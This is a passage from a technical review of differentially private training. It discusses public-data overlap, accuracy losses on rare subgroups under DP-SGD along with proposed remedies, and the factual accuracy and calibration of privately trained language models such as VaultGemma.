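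The same problem affects text. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, estimates a 9.5% overlap between a medical dataset and a large web collection, even though access to the medical dataset is restricted. For another dataset, about half of the training samples were in the pretraining data of OLMo-2, an open language model. When the researchers raised the share of overlapping samples, classifiers trained on the resulting synthetic text became more accurate, so overlap can inflate a score. Datasets with more estimated overlap also tended to be more vulnerable to membership inference, although other differences between the datasets might explain that.

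Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, responded to the argument about benchmarks by testing three tasks that differ greatly from CLIP's training data: finding tumors in images of lymph nodes and classifying two sets of satellite images. Without further training, CLIP did no better than chance on the tumor task and one of the satellite sets. Yet a simple private classifier built on CLIP's features beat private training from scratch on all three tasks, by up to 67 percentage points.

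They explain this with a model in which the public and private tasks share a small set of useful features but combine them differently. Public pretraining can find these features even if the public data contain no information about how to combine them for the private task. Private training then has to fit only a few numbers instead of many, so the noise does less damage. This is compatible with Xu and Chen's result that, in their small network, the loss after private fine-tuning grows as the public and private features diverge.

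Thaker and colleagues make a good case that pretraining can help on unfamiliar tasks, but their largest gains were on satellite images. On tumor images, the only medical data they tested, the gain was at most 4 points.

Tramèr and Kamath later helped to test medical images more thoroughly. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, trained models to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. These are their AUC scores in percent, where 50 is equivalent to guessing:

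| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network from scratch | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Hand-designed image features, no public data | 63.7 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| Network pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |

Pretraining on everyday photographs clearly helped, which supports Thaker and colleagues, but it helped the non-private network almost as much. At ε = 8, private training lowered the network's score by 4.3 points from scratch and 2.8 points after pretraining. At ε = 1, the drop was 6.5 points from scratch and 14.3 after pretraining. On ImageNet itself, by contrast, public pretraining almost eliminated the gap. All the models in the table score well below the best published non-private result, 95.1, so the drop could be different for a state-of-the-art system.

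Mokhtari and colleagues found that hand-designed features did better on chest X-rays at ε = 1 than any of the pretrained models they tried. Chen and colleagues got better results on a different set of chest X-rays by pretraining on other X-rays instead of web images. The X-rays used for pretraining also came from hospital patients, and they count as public only because the hospitals released them, without names, for research. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the more closely public data resemble the private data, the better the expected accuracy, but the more dubious the assumption that the public data aren't sensitive. The review also finds that language models seem to adapt well even to private text that differs from their pretraining data, while the evidence for images is less clear.

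None of these accuracy results resolves the objection about sensitive web data. Pretraining on openly licensed text, as Chen and colleagues did, helps with consent, but licensed text can still contain personal details. VaultGemma has no separate public stage and protects every training sequence, but it loses much more accuracy.

### What average loss hides

Scaling laws that predict average loss don't distinguish between models that have the same average but may fail on different inputs. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test depend on rare knowledge. If a model's loss rises by 5 on those tokens and stays the same on the rest, its average loss rises by only 0.05, even though it has lost nearly all of its rare knowledge. If its loss instead rises by 0.05 on every token, the average rises by the same amount, but users might never notice the difference.

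Benchmark averages can also hide differences. *VaultGemma* and the largest version of GPT-2 do about equally well overall but differ on individual tests. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the two on factual accuracy. A good average after public pretraining also doesn't guarantee that small groups benefit equally.

Two training runs with the same loss and the same reported ε can still differ in privacy. McKenna and colleagues compared setups with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁸ that differed only in batch size and the noise needed to keep that guarantee. Some had nearly the same predicted loss but very different vulnerability to membership inference. This is possible because two runs with the same ε at one value of δ can have different ε at other values. McKenna and colleagues recommend that developers report this extra vulnerability alongside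 ε, since tuning for the lowest loss could otherwise increase it unnoticed.

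## Accuracy on rare subgroups

A private model can nearly match an ordinary one on average and still do much worse on a small group. Researchers use the term *disparate impact* for a larger loss of accuracy in some groups or classes than in others. Feldman's theory predicts it for groups with few examples. But most of the experiments below use ε between 2 and 10 and groups with hundreds of examples. In that range, the privacy guarantee itself does little to restrict what a model can learn about a group, so most of the loss must come from how DP-SGD works.

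### Faces, tweets, species and Reddit posts

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, drew attention to the problem with four kinds of data.

In the first test, an image network learned to tell men from women using 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. DP-SGD lowered accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) later reported a gap of about 12 points. That figure is uncertain because the test set had the same proportions as the training set, so it contained only about 83 darker-skinned faces, and each one changes the group's accuracy by more than a point. These faces also came mainly from a different photo collection, so the style of the photographs may explain part of the gap. In a related test of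 age classification, with 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin color, the private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups. The groups with the lowest accuracy without private training lost the most.

The second test was to label tweets as positive or negative, with 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. The original task had proved too hard for private training, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made it easier by giving 90% of the tweets an emoji that indicated both the sentiment and the group. A model could therefore do well by learning a few emoji, but each emoji for the smaller group appeared in only about 450 tweets. At ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, private models classified the larger group's tweets almost perfectly but lost much more accuracy on the smaller group than the ordinary model did. This is a good test of whether DP-SGD can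 learn a rare signal, but it provides little evidence about dialect.

The third test used 60,000 photographs of plants and animals in eight classes, ranging in size from 1,119 images (ray-finned fish) to 20,574 (birds). At ε = 4.67, the private model almost matched the ordinary one on the large classes but did significantly worse on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception, because both models recognized them well even though they were fairly rare in the data.

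The last test trained a next-word model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The private models reached about the same overall accuracy as the ordinary one, around 18%, but used a smaller vocabulary. They did worse for users who wrote with 500 to 1,000 different words and much better for users with tiny vocabularies, whose posts were mostly symbols that the experiment had merged into a single token. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't report ε for this test, but their formula gives a noise multiplier of about 0.01, far too low for a meaningful privacy guarantee. With so little noise, clipping probably caused most of the shift toward common words.

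Both language tests used small recurrent networks, an older design, so they are weak evidence about large pretrained models.

### Clipping and noise do more harm together

To find the cause, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of 8s in a training set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary network still recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With either clipping or noise alone, it recognized 93% of 8s. With both, at ε = 6.23, it recognized only 77% of 8s but still 98% of 2s.

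The lengths of the gradients suggest why. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the network learned them slowly and their gradients stayed long. Without clipping, those gradients were long enough to outweigh the noise. With clipping but no noise, the shortened gradients could still gradually adjust parts of the network that the other digits didn't affect. With both, the algorithm cut gradients longer than 100 down to length 1 and then added noise of similar size. After 60 passes over the data, the gradients for 8s still had an average length of about 110, so the network was far from having learned them.

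Longer training didn't close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but also raised ε, because the dataset stayed the same size. The private network couldn't learn the digit from only 50 images at any ε below 10.

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the experiment and found a much larger effect. At ε = 6.55, accuracy fell by 7 points on 2s and by 68 points, to 25%, on 8s.

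Much of the difference between the two studies seems to come from tuning. Both used the same network, batch size, noise multiplier and clipping threshold, but Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05. They also tried higher clipping thresholds, raising the noise in proportion so that ε stayed the same. At a threshold of 5, the drop in accuracy on 8s shrank from 68 points to 11, leaving accuracy at 82%, close to the 77% in the original experiment. Raising the threshold and the noise fivefold has much the same effect as raising the learning rate fivefold, to the original 0.05. Bad tuning can therefore greatly exaggerate the harm that private training does to a small group. But tuning didn't remove the harm, because accuracy on 8s still fell by 11 points, compared with 1.5 points on 2s.

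### Why group size alone doesn't predict who loses

Xu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict income from two sets of census records, known as Adult and Dutch. For each set they compared the original data with a sample in which they had changed the balance between men and women:

| Data | Men | Women | ε | Points lost, men | Points lost, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
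| Adult, balanced | 14,000 | 14,000 | 3.99 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 2.66 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3.29 | 8.6 | 24.0 |

In the original Adult data, men were the majority and had lower accuracy than women without privacy, and they lost more accuracy under private training. In the original Dutch data, the two groups were equally large and men had the higher accuracy without privacy, but they lost three times as much as women. A lower starting accuracy could explain the Adult result but not the Dutch one. Group size does matter, since women lost more than men once two-thirds of the women were removed from the Dutch data.

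What the groups with the larger losses had in common was longer gradients. Xu and colleagues explain this with a simplified calculation for a single training step. If a batch contains b_k examples from group k, the error that privacy adds to the group's average gradient is at most

C / (b_k · ε) + (1 / b_k) · Σ max(0, |gᵢ| − C),

where C is the clipping threshold and ε the privacy spent on that step. The first term is the noise, which matters less for a larger group. The second is the average length that clipping removes, which depends on how hard the group's examples are for the model. A small group usually has long gradients because the model has had little chance to learn it, but a large group can have them too if its data are complicated. This agrees with the two-layer theory of Xu and Chen, in which a group can lose either because it is rare or because its distinguishing feature is weak.

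The gap can also grow as training goes on. Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, trained networks to detect smiles in 30,000 photographs of celebrities and varied the share of men from 30% down to 0.1%. The difference in accuracy between women and men kept widening during private training but stayed about the same during ordinary training. They suggest a feedback loop in which, as the model gets better at women's faces, more of the men's images become outliers with large gradients, clipping shrinks those gradients, and accuracy on men falls further behind. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the gradients measured on the digits.

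When men made up 30% of the data, private training widened the final gap by 5.1 points at ε = 16.2 and by 5.2 points at ε = 4.98. When the data included only 30 men, it widened the gap by 19 points at ε = 16.2 and by 52 points at ε = 4.98.

Stricter privacy didn't always widen the gap. At ε = 1.15, the gap was often the smallest of the three private settings, but the model had become bad for everyone, including men. In the data with 10% men, its overall accuracy on a yes-or-no question was 71%, compared with 92% without privacy.

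### Clipping changes the direction of the update

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* that clipping long gradients does more harm by changing the direction of the average update than by shortening it. A higher learning rate could make up for the shortening.

Suppose a batch has nine common examples whose gradients have length 1 and point east, and one rare example whose gradient has length 10 and points north. Their sum points about 48 degrees north of east, so a step in that direction helps both groups. If the algorithm clips every gradient to length 1, the sum points about 6 degrees north of east, and a step in that direction does little for the rare example. No learning rate can correct this, and the same bias recurs at every step.

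Esipova and colleagues separated the effects of clipping on the length and direction of updates. They trained networks on the digits without added noise, with 8s making up about 1% of the data. When the updates had the right direction but the length produced by clipping, the network recognized 99.0% of 2s and 93.5% of 8s. Those figures were 96.8% and 84.1% when the length was right but the direction was the one produced by clipping. Accuracy was therefore lower with the wrong direction than with the wrong length for both digits, especially the rare 8s.

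They conclude that misalignment is the most important cause of disparate impact, since random noise is equally likely to push in any direction and tends to cancel out over many steps. The experiment supports this for clipping on its own. It doesn't explain why adding noise to clipped gradients lowered accuracy on 8s by another 16 points in the earlier experiment, so noise probably matters more than this argument implies.

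### Evidence that the gap need not grow

Several studies have found little or no disparate impact. The most thorough is by Berrada and colleagues, who took a network of 72 million parameters pretrained on 14 million ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it on two large collections of chest X-rays. At ε = 8, the private model's AUC was 89.2% on one collection, compared with 90.0% without privacy, and 79.5% on the other, compared with 81.1%.

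They then compared the AUC for the whole population with the AUC for groups defined by age, sex, race, type of insurance and some combinations of these. Averaged over 20 training runs, the gaps were about as large in private models as in ordinary ones. The differences between the two kinds of model varied more for small groups, but they centered on zero at every group size. The results were slightly less consistent at stricter privacy settings. On one collection, the largest gap between a group and the population shrank as ε rose from 0.5 to 8. Ordinary models had larger maximum gaps than private ones for age and insurance, and smaller ones for race and sex.

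Berrada and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. The private network reached 81% accuracy at ε = 8 and the ordinary one 93%, and the private network's accuracy varied more between classes. But when they stopped ordinary training early, at about 80% accuracy, the variation was similar. When every class has the same number of images, a network trained with DP-SGD seems to make the same pattern of errors as any undertrained network.

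This comparison suggests that better private training would shrink the gaps along with the overall loss. But a hospital that adopts private training today gets the less accurate model, and its patients bear any resulting losses.

The result also stopped holding once a class became rare enough. Trained on half or a quarter of the cat images, the private network did about as well on cats as an ordinary one of similar overall accuracy. Trained on a tenth, about 500 images, it never labeled anything a cat, although its overall accuracy was still about 75%. For cars, an easier class, the private network again fell behind only when trained on a tenth of the images. In the digit experiment, 500 images had been enough for 77% accuracy. The number of examples DP-SGD needs therefore depends heavily on how hard they are to learn.

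Berrada and colleagues trained 50 networks at each ε and found that accuracy on a given class varied so much between runs that it was unclear which class did worst. One network might label too many dogs as cats and another too many cats as dogs. Averaging the weights over recent training steps reduced this variation. The variation is a reason for caution about earlier results from single training runs, but it can't explain the result on rare digits, which Esipova and colleagues reproduced over five runs with little variation.

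Another medical study, *Private, fair and accurate* (2023), used 193,311 chest X-rays and 1,625 abdominal CT scans for detecting pancreatic cancer. It reports excellent accuracy and fairness with private training. One of its fairness measures compares how often each group gets a positive prediction rather than how often the predictions are right, so this result doesn't directly contradict the findings on accuracy.

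The theoretical case comes from Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*. Their proof has two steps. First, a small change in a model's parameters can change its accuracy on a group only slightly, unless the model is close to undecided about many of the group's members. Second, private training moves the parameters only a limited distance from where ordinary training would have put them. Together these imply that the change in a group's relative accuracy is at most about

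χ_k · √p / (n · ε),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of records in the whole dataset, and χ_k is larger when the model is less confident about the group.

At ε = 1, the bound allows the accuracy gap to change by up to 9.8 points with 182,339 records about celebrity photographs, but by only up to 0.26 points with about 1.5 million census records. The changes observed in the experiments were smaller than these bounds.

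However, the proof covers only models with a single best solution, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and not deep networks. It also assumes that every example's gradient is short enough that the algorithm never has to clip it, which leaves out the mechanism that Esipova and colleagues consider most important. The theory is therefore compatible with the large losses that Xu and colleagues found on census data, also with logistic regression, because they clipped gradients and had far fewer records.

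### Why the results disagree

Pretraining is an obvious candidate, but it can't be the whole explanation. The networks that did badly on small classes of species, and on men's smiles, had also started from ImageNet. The amount of noise differed much more:

| Experiment | ε | Batch size | Noise-batch ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, 30% men (Farrand and colleagues) | 4.98 | 32 | 1 in 46 | gap 5.2 points wider |
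| Species (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov) | 4.67 | 32 | 1 in 53 | small classes lose much more |
| Digits (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov) | 6.23 | 256 | 1 in 320 | 20 points lost on 8s, 1 on 2s |
| Chest X-rays (Berrada and colleagues) | 8 | 4,096 | 1 in 4,800 | gaps about the same |

Each update in the X-ray experiment had about a hundredth of the noise in the first two experiments. Smaller batches allow more steps, and some of the noise averages out over those steps. After a rough correction for this, the X-ray model still had only about a twentieth as much noise. It needed so little mainly because it trained on 259,000 images instead of 30,000 to 60,000.

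The groups also differed in kind. A network can't learn to recognize 8s from images of other digits, because the shapes are too different. Pneumonia presumably looks much the same in men's and women's X-rays, so a small demographic group can benefit from what the model learns about everyone else. Berrada and colleagues caution that a group may need to be some minimum size, which could depend on how similar it is to the other groups.

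The choice of metric could matter too. A group's AUC measures how well the model ranks the group's sick members above its healthy ones. If a private model underestimated risk by the same amount for everyone in a small group, the group's AUC wouldn't change, but a doctor who used the same cutoff for all patients would miss more cases in that group.

None of the experiments described here varied all these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. But the results are fairly consistent. Disparate impact is small when data are plentiful, noise is low and the groups resemble one another, and large when a group has a few hundred examples or fewer and the model can't learn about it from other data.

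### Remedies and their costs

The usual fixes for unbalanced data, such as training on rare examples more often, weaken the privacy guarantee because they increase the influence of individual records. Researchers have therefore modified DP-SGD itself.

Xu and colleagues proposed DPSGD-F, which gives each group its own clipping threshold:

C_k = C₀ × (1 + share of group k's gradients longer than C₀ / share of all gradients longer than C₀).

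The algorithm adds noise to the counts used to compute these shares, so using them weakens the privacy guarantee only slightly. On the unbalanced digits, it reduced the accuracy loss on 8s from 68 points to 4.3 and the loss on 2s from 7 points to 2.8. A cruder method that weighted examples by group size made the two losses equal at 15 points each, partly by making the model worse at 2s.

Under group-specific clipping, the group that the method helps most has the weakest privacy. The stated ε holds for that group, which has the highest threshold, and the other groups get stronger protection. Other researchers have also had less success with the method. In the experiments of Esipova and colleagues, accuracy still fell by 25 points on 8s, compared with 8.5 on 2s. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, couldn't get good overall accuracy with it on most of their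 datasets.

Kulynych and colleagues instead proposed DP-IS-SGD, which uses importance sampling: it draws examples from small groups into batches more often. With ordinary training this often fails, because a large network simply memorizes the few rare examples and does no better on new ones. Private training limits the gap between training and test accuracy, and they prove that a similar limit holds on average for small groups. If the model does well on a group's training examples, it should therefore do well on new ones too. (Like the overall limit, this one is weak at the values of ε they used, but the measured gap did shrink as ε fell.)

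On photographs of celebrities, at ε between 2 and 12, DP-IS-SGD reduced the accuracy gap between groups by 40 to 60 points and lowered average accuracy by about 8 points. It did much worse on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, where overall accuracy fell sharply. The privacy guarantee has to hold even for the record that the algorithm samples most often. The algorithm samples members of smaller groups more often, so it needs more noise for the same ε, and much more when a group is tiny.

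Both methods need to know which group each training example belongs to, and labels such as race or health status may themselves be sensitive. Esipova and colleagues avoid this with *global scaling*. Their algorithm multiplies all gradients in a batch by the same factor, which preserves the direction of their sum, and clips only those that are still too long. These are the results for standard DP-SGD and the improved version:

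| Group | No privacy | DP-SGD | Global scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 (ε = 5.9) | 98.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Digit 8, about 1% of the data | 84.3% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| Faces without glasses (ε = 2.49) | 95.8% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| Faces with glasses | 89.7% | 74.0% | 84.5% |

Scaling down every gradient shrinks the useful signal relative to the noise, which could slow learning, yet accuracy rose for every group. A weak baseline may explain part of the improvement, since standard DP-SGD had reached 98% on 2s and 77% on 8s in the original experiment, though with a different network. Even with global scaling, the rare digit lost 19 points of accuracy and the common one lost 6.

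PATE, the method based on teachers' votes, may also reduce accuracy on small groups less than DP-SGD does. Berrada and colleagues cite an experiment on an unbalanced set of digits in which the rare class did much worse under DP-SGD than under PATE. This is a little surprising because PATE gives the student no label when the teachers disagree, but a class with several hundred examples can provide many of the teachers with at least one example each.

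## Rare facts and false statements in language models

A language model that hasn't learned a rare fact can write any false statement that sounds right, while a classifier that has learned too little about a rare group can only choose among a few wrong labels. Researchers call these false statements *hallucinations*.

Feldman's long-tail theory suggests that private training should prevent a model from learning many rare facts. Some evidence indicates that the theory applies to text as well as images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) found that text classifiers lost more accuracy when they trained without the most memorized examples than without random ones. But the theory doesn't predict what a language model will write in place of a fact it hasn't learned.

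### Private fine-tuning on new Wikipedia articles

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They needed facts that the model couldn't already know, so they chose GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model whose training data contain nothing from after 2020, and collected Wikipedia articles created later, 124 on AI and 231 on science. Most of the AI articles describe things that didn't exist in 2020, such as the chatbot DeepSeek. The same thing often appears in several articles, which gives a private model some chance of learning about it. Many of the science articles cover older subjects, such as malaria therapy.

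Ramesh and colleagues mixed these articles with 20,000 others from Wikipedia and fine-tuned GPT-J to write an article when given its title. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. They scored the generated articles with FactScore, a method that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. A language model splits the generated article into short claims that can each be checked. Ramesh and colleagues also filtered out repetitive claims.
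2. A search finds the relevant passages in the real Wikipedia article.
3. A language model judges whether those passages support each claim.
4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

FactScore doesn't penalize a model for leaving things out. It does penalize true claims that the reference article happens not to contain. These are the average scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

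| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.5% (33.2–42.0) | 56.1% (52.6–59.5) |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.6% (29.2–38.2) | 53.6% (50.1–57.1) |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.4% (27.3–35.7) | 53.6% (50.1–57.1) |
| Original GPT-J | 32.9% (28.4–37.5) | 51.9% (48.9–55.0) |

The private models scored 2.5 to 6 points lower than the ordinary one. The intervals overlap, but Ramesh and colleagues also ran a more sensitive test, comparing the models topic by topic using each model's worst article on each topic. All the differences were statistically significant except the one at ε = 16 on AI. The result depends somewhat on which language model judges the articles. With one alternative judge, the gap at ε = 8 on science was still about 3 points. With another, it was 1.7 points, and it disappeared when the models wrote with more randomness.

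Human raters found a larger difference than FactScore did. Computer science students rated claims from 30 AI topics, 15 on which both models had scored at least 50% and 15 on which both had scored lower. On the higher-scoring topics, they judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims true, compared with 43% for the private model at ε = 16. The reference article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. So some of the private model's unsupported claims were true, and these probably came from GPT-J's earlier training. On the lower-scoring topics, the students judged 18% of the ordinary model's claims and 17% of the private model's true. The sample is small, but it suggests that FactScore may understate the difference.

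Private fine-tuning didn't seem to damage older knowledge. On 250 Wikipedia articles that were probably in its original training data, GPT-J scored 29.7% without fine-tuning, 30.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 29.5% at ε = 16 and 30.6% at ε = 8 after private fine-tuning.

The ordinary run used batches of 8 and the private runs used batches of 4,096, so the ordinary model received almost 400 times as many updates. Private training needs large batches, and Ramesh and colleagues partly compensated for the smaller number of updates by giving the private ones more weight. But there was no ordinary run with the same large batches, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from clipping and noise.

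### Fewer true claims rather than more false ones

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private models hallucinate more. In terms of the share of claims, they do. In terms of the number of claims, the picture is different. Multiplying the average number of claims per article by the average score gives approximately:

| Model | Supported, AI | Unsupported, AI | Supported, science | Unsupported, science |
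|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 4.2 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| ε = 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| ε = 8 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

The private models made about as many unsupported claims as the ordinary one, and fewer supported claims. Ramesh and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate count that grouped similar claims. The main exception was the private model at ε = 8, which repeated more false claims across its science articles than the ordinary one, with 633 recurring groups compared with 560.

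This looks more like a failure to learn new facts than a new tendency to invent things. The private models' scores were also close to those of the original GPT-J, which had not been trained on the articles. Ramesh and colleagues argue that the private models weren't relying only on what they had learned before fine-tuning, because their predictions differed more from the original model's on the new articles than on old ones. That shows fine-tuning changed the predictions, but the change could be in style or vocabulary rather than knowledge.

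Another of their tests supports the simpler explanation. When they left the new articles out of fine-tuning, the private models scored about 4 to 5 points *higher* on them than the ordinary model did. The ordinary model's lead in the main experiment therefore seems to come from learning the new articles, which the private models mostly failed to do. (Two of the science averages in this test are too high to be consistent with the quartiles reported beside them, but the medians also put both private models above the ordinary one.)

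The test scores are also unstable. At ε = 8, the private model scored 37.4% on the AI articles without training on them and 31.6% after training. Training on the articles shouldn't make a model less accurate about them, so differences of a few points between runs may not mean much.

A smaller share of true claims is still a problem for users, because the private models kept writing when they lacked the facts. Their AI articles averaged 80 to 82 words, compared with 87 for the ordinary model. Asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system that designs algorithms, the ordinary model described scientific software but got its purpose wrong, while both private models repeatedly described a video game. However, GPT-J isn't trained to admit ignorance, and Ramesh and colleagues didn't test methods that teach a model to do so. A chatbot with such training might decline to answer.

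### How noise could produce false statements

Ramesh and colleagues propose that private training flattens a model's next-token probabilities. Suppose an ordinary model gives the right next word a probability of 70% and three wrong words 10% each. A private model might give the right word 40% and each wrong one 20%. At a *temperature* of 0.3, the low-randomness setting used in the main experiment, the ordinary model would choose the right word over 99% of the time, and the private model about 77% of the time. If the noise also makes a wrong word the most probable, a low temperature makes things worse, because the model will choose that word almost every time.

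Two measures of flattening, the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability and the entropy of the predictions, rose as ε fell. Both rose on old and new articles alike, but accuracy fell only on the new ones, so flattening alone can't explain the errors.

To check whether private training reordered the model's predictions, the researchers compared the sets of tokens that covered 90% of the probability in the private and ordinary models. At ε = 16, the overlap was 0.71 on old articles and 0.62 on new ones, where 1 would mean identical sets. They take this as a sign that private training shifts probability to incorrect words when the material is new. However, the ordinary model's predictions about the new articles had also changed because it had learned them, so the overlap would fall even if noise had never moved a wrong word ahead of a right one.

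#### Facts seen only once

Ramesh and colleagues connect their mechanism to a theorem that Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024. It concerns the *monofact rate*, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If this share is high, there are probably many more facts that don't appear at all. A model with well-calibrated probabilities has to reserve some probability for these unseen facts, but it can't tell them apart from false statements of the same kind. Roughly,

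hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration.

If the monofact rate were 30% and the model were perfectly calibrated, at least about 30% of the model's output would be false. Miscalibration lowers this minimum. Miao and Kearns (2026) deliberately made a model overconfident about facts in its training data, which reduced hallucinations by up to 40%.

Ramesh and colleagues repeated this test with a *bigram* model, which predicts each word only from the one before it. They combined 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places into 25,000 possible statements and declared 2,000 of them true. The model learned from 200 statements drawn from the true ones, then generated 3,000 statements. Making it overconfident about some training facts reduced false statements modestly and unevenly. Adding noise to its word counts for privacy steadily increased the number of false statements.

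The bigram test was almost bound to produce false statements. Of the 1,000 possible pairs of a person and a food, at least 800 never appeared in the training data. The privacy method adds random noise to every count and sets negative results to zero, so about half of the unseen pairs end up with a positive count. At ε = 1, this would add about 1,200 imaginary observations to the 200 real ones. DP-SGD instead adds noise to weights that a network uses for many predictions at once, so its effect on any one unseen combination is much harder to predict. The bigram test shows that noise can create false statements, but it is weak evidence about how large language models do so.

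The theorem suggests a different link to privacy. An ordinary model may be able to learn a fact from one or a few records, while a private model may need many more. A private model may therefore fail to learn facts that appear two or five times, and the share of facts it has to guess would then be larger than the monofact rate alone implies. None of these studies measured this, but it would explain why the private models made fewer true claims, without assuming that private training has a special effect on word order.

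#### Flat predictions and overconfident classifiers

Flattened predictions can still be well calibrated. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines a text generator as calibrated when its entropy matches its loss on real text, so a model that has learned less and has a higher loss should also have higher entropy. Ramesh and colleagues measured only the entropy, so their results don't show that the private models were miscalibrated.

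In classifiers, private training has the opposite effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, 2022) fine-tuned pretrained models on text and images and compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the private model at ε = 8 was right 83% of the time but had an average confidence of about 99%. Its calibration error was 16.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the ordinary model.

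Lower accuracy didn't explain the privately trained model's worse calibration. When Zhang and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, so that both models were about equally accurate, the ordinary model was still much better calibrated. Clipping seems to be the main cause, because training with noise but no clipping gave high accuracy and low calibration error. A plausible reason is that confident mistakes produce large gradients, which would normally reduce the model's confidence, and clipping shrinks those gradients.

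The miscalibration caused by DP-SGD is fairly easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues set aside 10% of the private data and used it, again with DP, to rescale the finished model's confidence without weakening the privacy guarantee. This reduced calibration error about threefold across seven tasks, with little loss of accuracy. *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics* (2021) had also reported that DP-SGD harms calibration, and proposed a different training method to fix this. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, that method made both accuracy and calibration worse.

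The two sets of results are compatible, because a private model's predictions could be flatter than an ordinary model's and still be more confident than its accuracy justifies. But the results make it hard to blame hallucinations on miscalibration in general. If private training also made text generators overconfident, Kalai and Vempala's inequality would allow a lower rate of hallucination. Rescaling a model's confidence can show a user which answers to distrust, but it can't supply the missing facts.

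### VaultGemma's accuracy on Wikipedia topics

Private fine-tuning adds a little knowledge to a model that already has a lot. VaultGemma, which Google trained with DP from the start, had to acquire all of its knowledge under a guarantee of ε = 2 per sequence. Ramesh and colleagues gave it the same article-writing task and compared it with models trained without privacy:

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older Wikipedia articles |
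|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1B, private) | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma was clearly less accurate than the other Gemma models, and the gap was larger than in the fine-tuning experiment. But private training is not the only difference between VaultGemma and these models. Gemma 2 trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many parameters, and larger models store more facts. Gemma 3 is about the same size but has newer data and a newer training recipe. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions, may also have given the small Gemma models an advantage. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that no exactly matched model exists and that they could not afford to train one.

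More surprisingly, GPT-2 XL equaled VaultGemma on science, even though OpenAI released it in 2019 and excluded Wikipedia from its training data. GPT-2 XL was slightly better on the models' worst article for each topic. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private pretraining can leave a model about as inaccurate as one that never saw the articles.

Many of the new articles covered older subjects, such as the Harvard Six Cities study of air pollution and the history of public health in Chicago, which GPT-2 XL could have read about on other websites. The AI articles are a better test of newer knowledge, and VaultGemma was 15.5 points ahead on them. So private pretraining let it learn about things that many documents mention. The AI articles are still an imperfect test, because some describe products from 2025, such as GPT-4.5, which can't be in data that Google assembled for a 2024 model.

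### Reading VaultGemma's benchmark scores

Google's own benchmarks seem at first to show a special loss of facts. On TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions without providing a source, VaultGemma answered 11.24% correctly and Gemma 3 answered 39.75%. No other score fell nearly as much in proportion. But the other tests offer a choice of answers, so a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter to a half of them right. The last column below subtracts the score expected from guessing before comparing the two models. The other figures come from Google's technical report on VaultGemma:

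| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) | Share of Gemma 3's lead over guessing that VaultGemma keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
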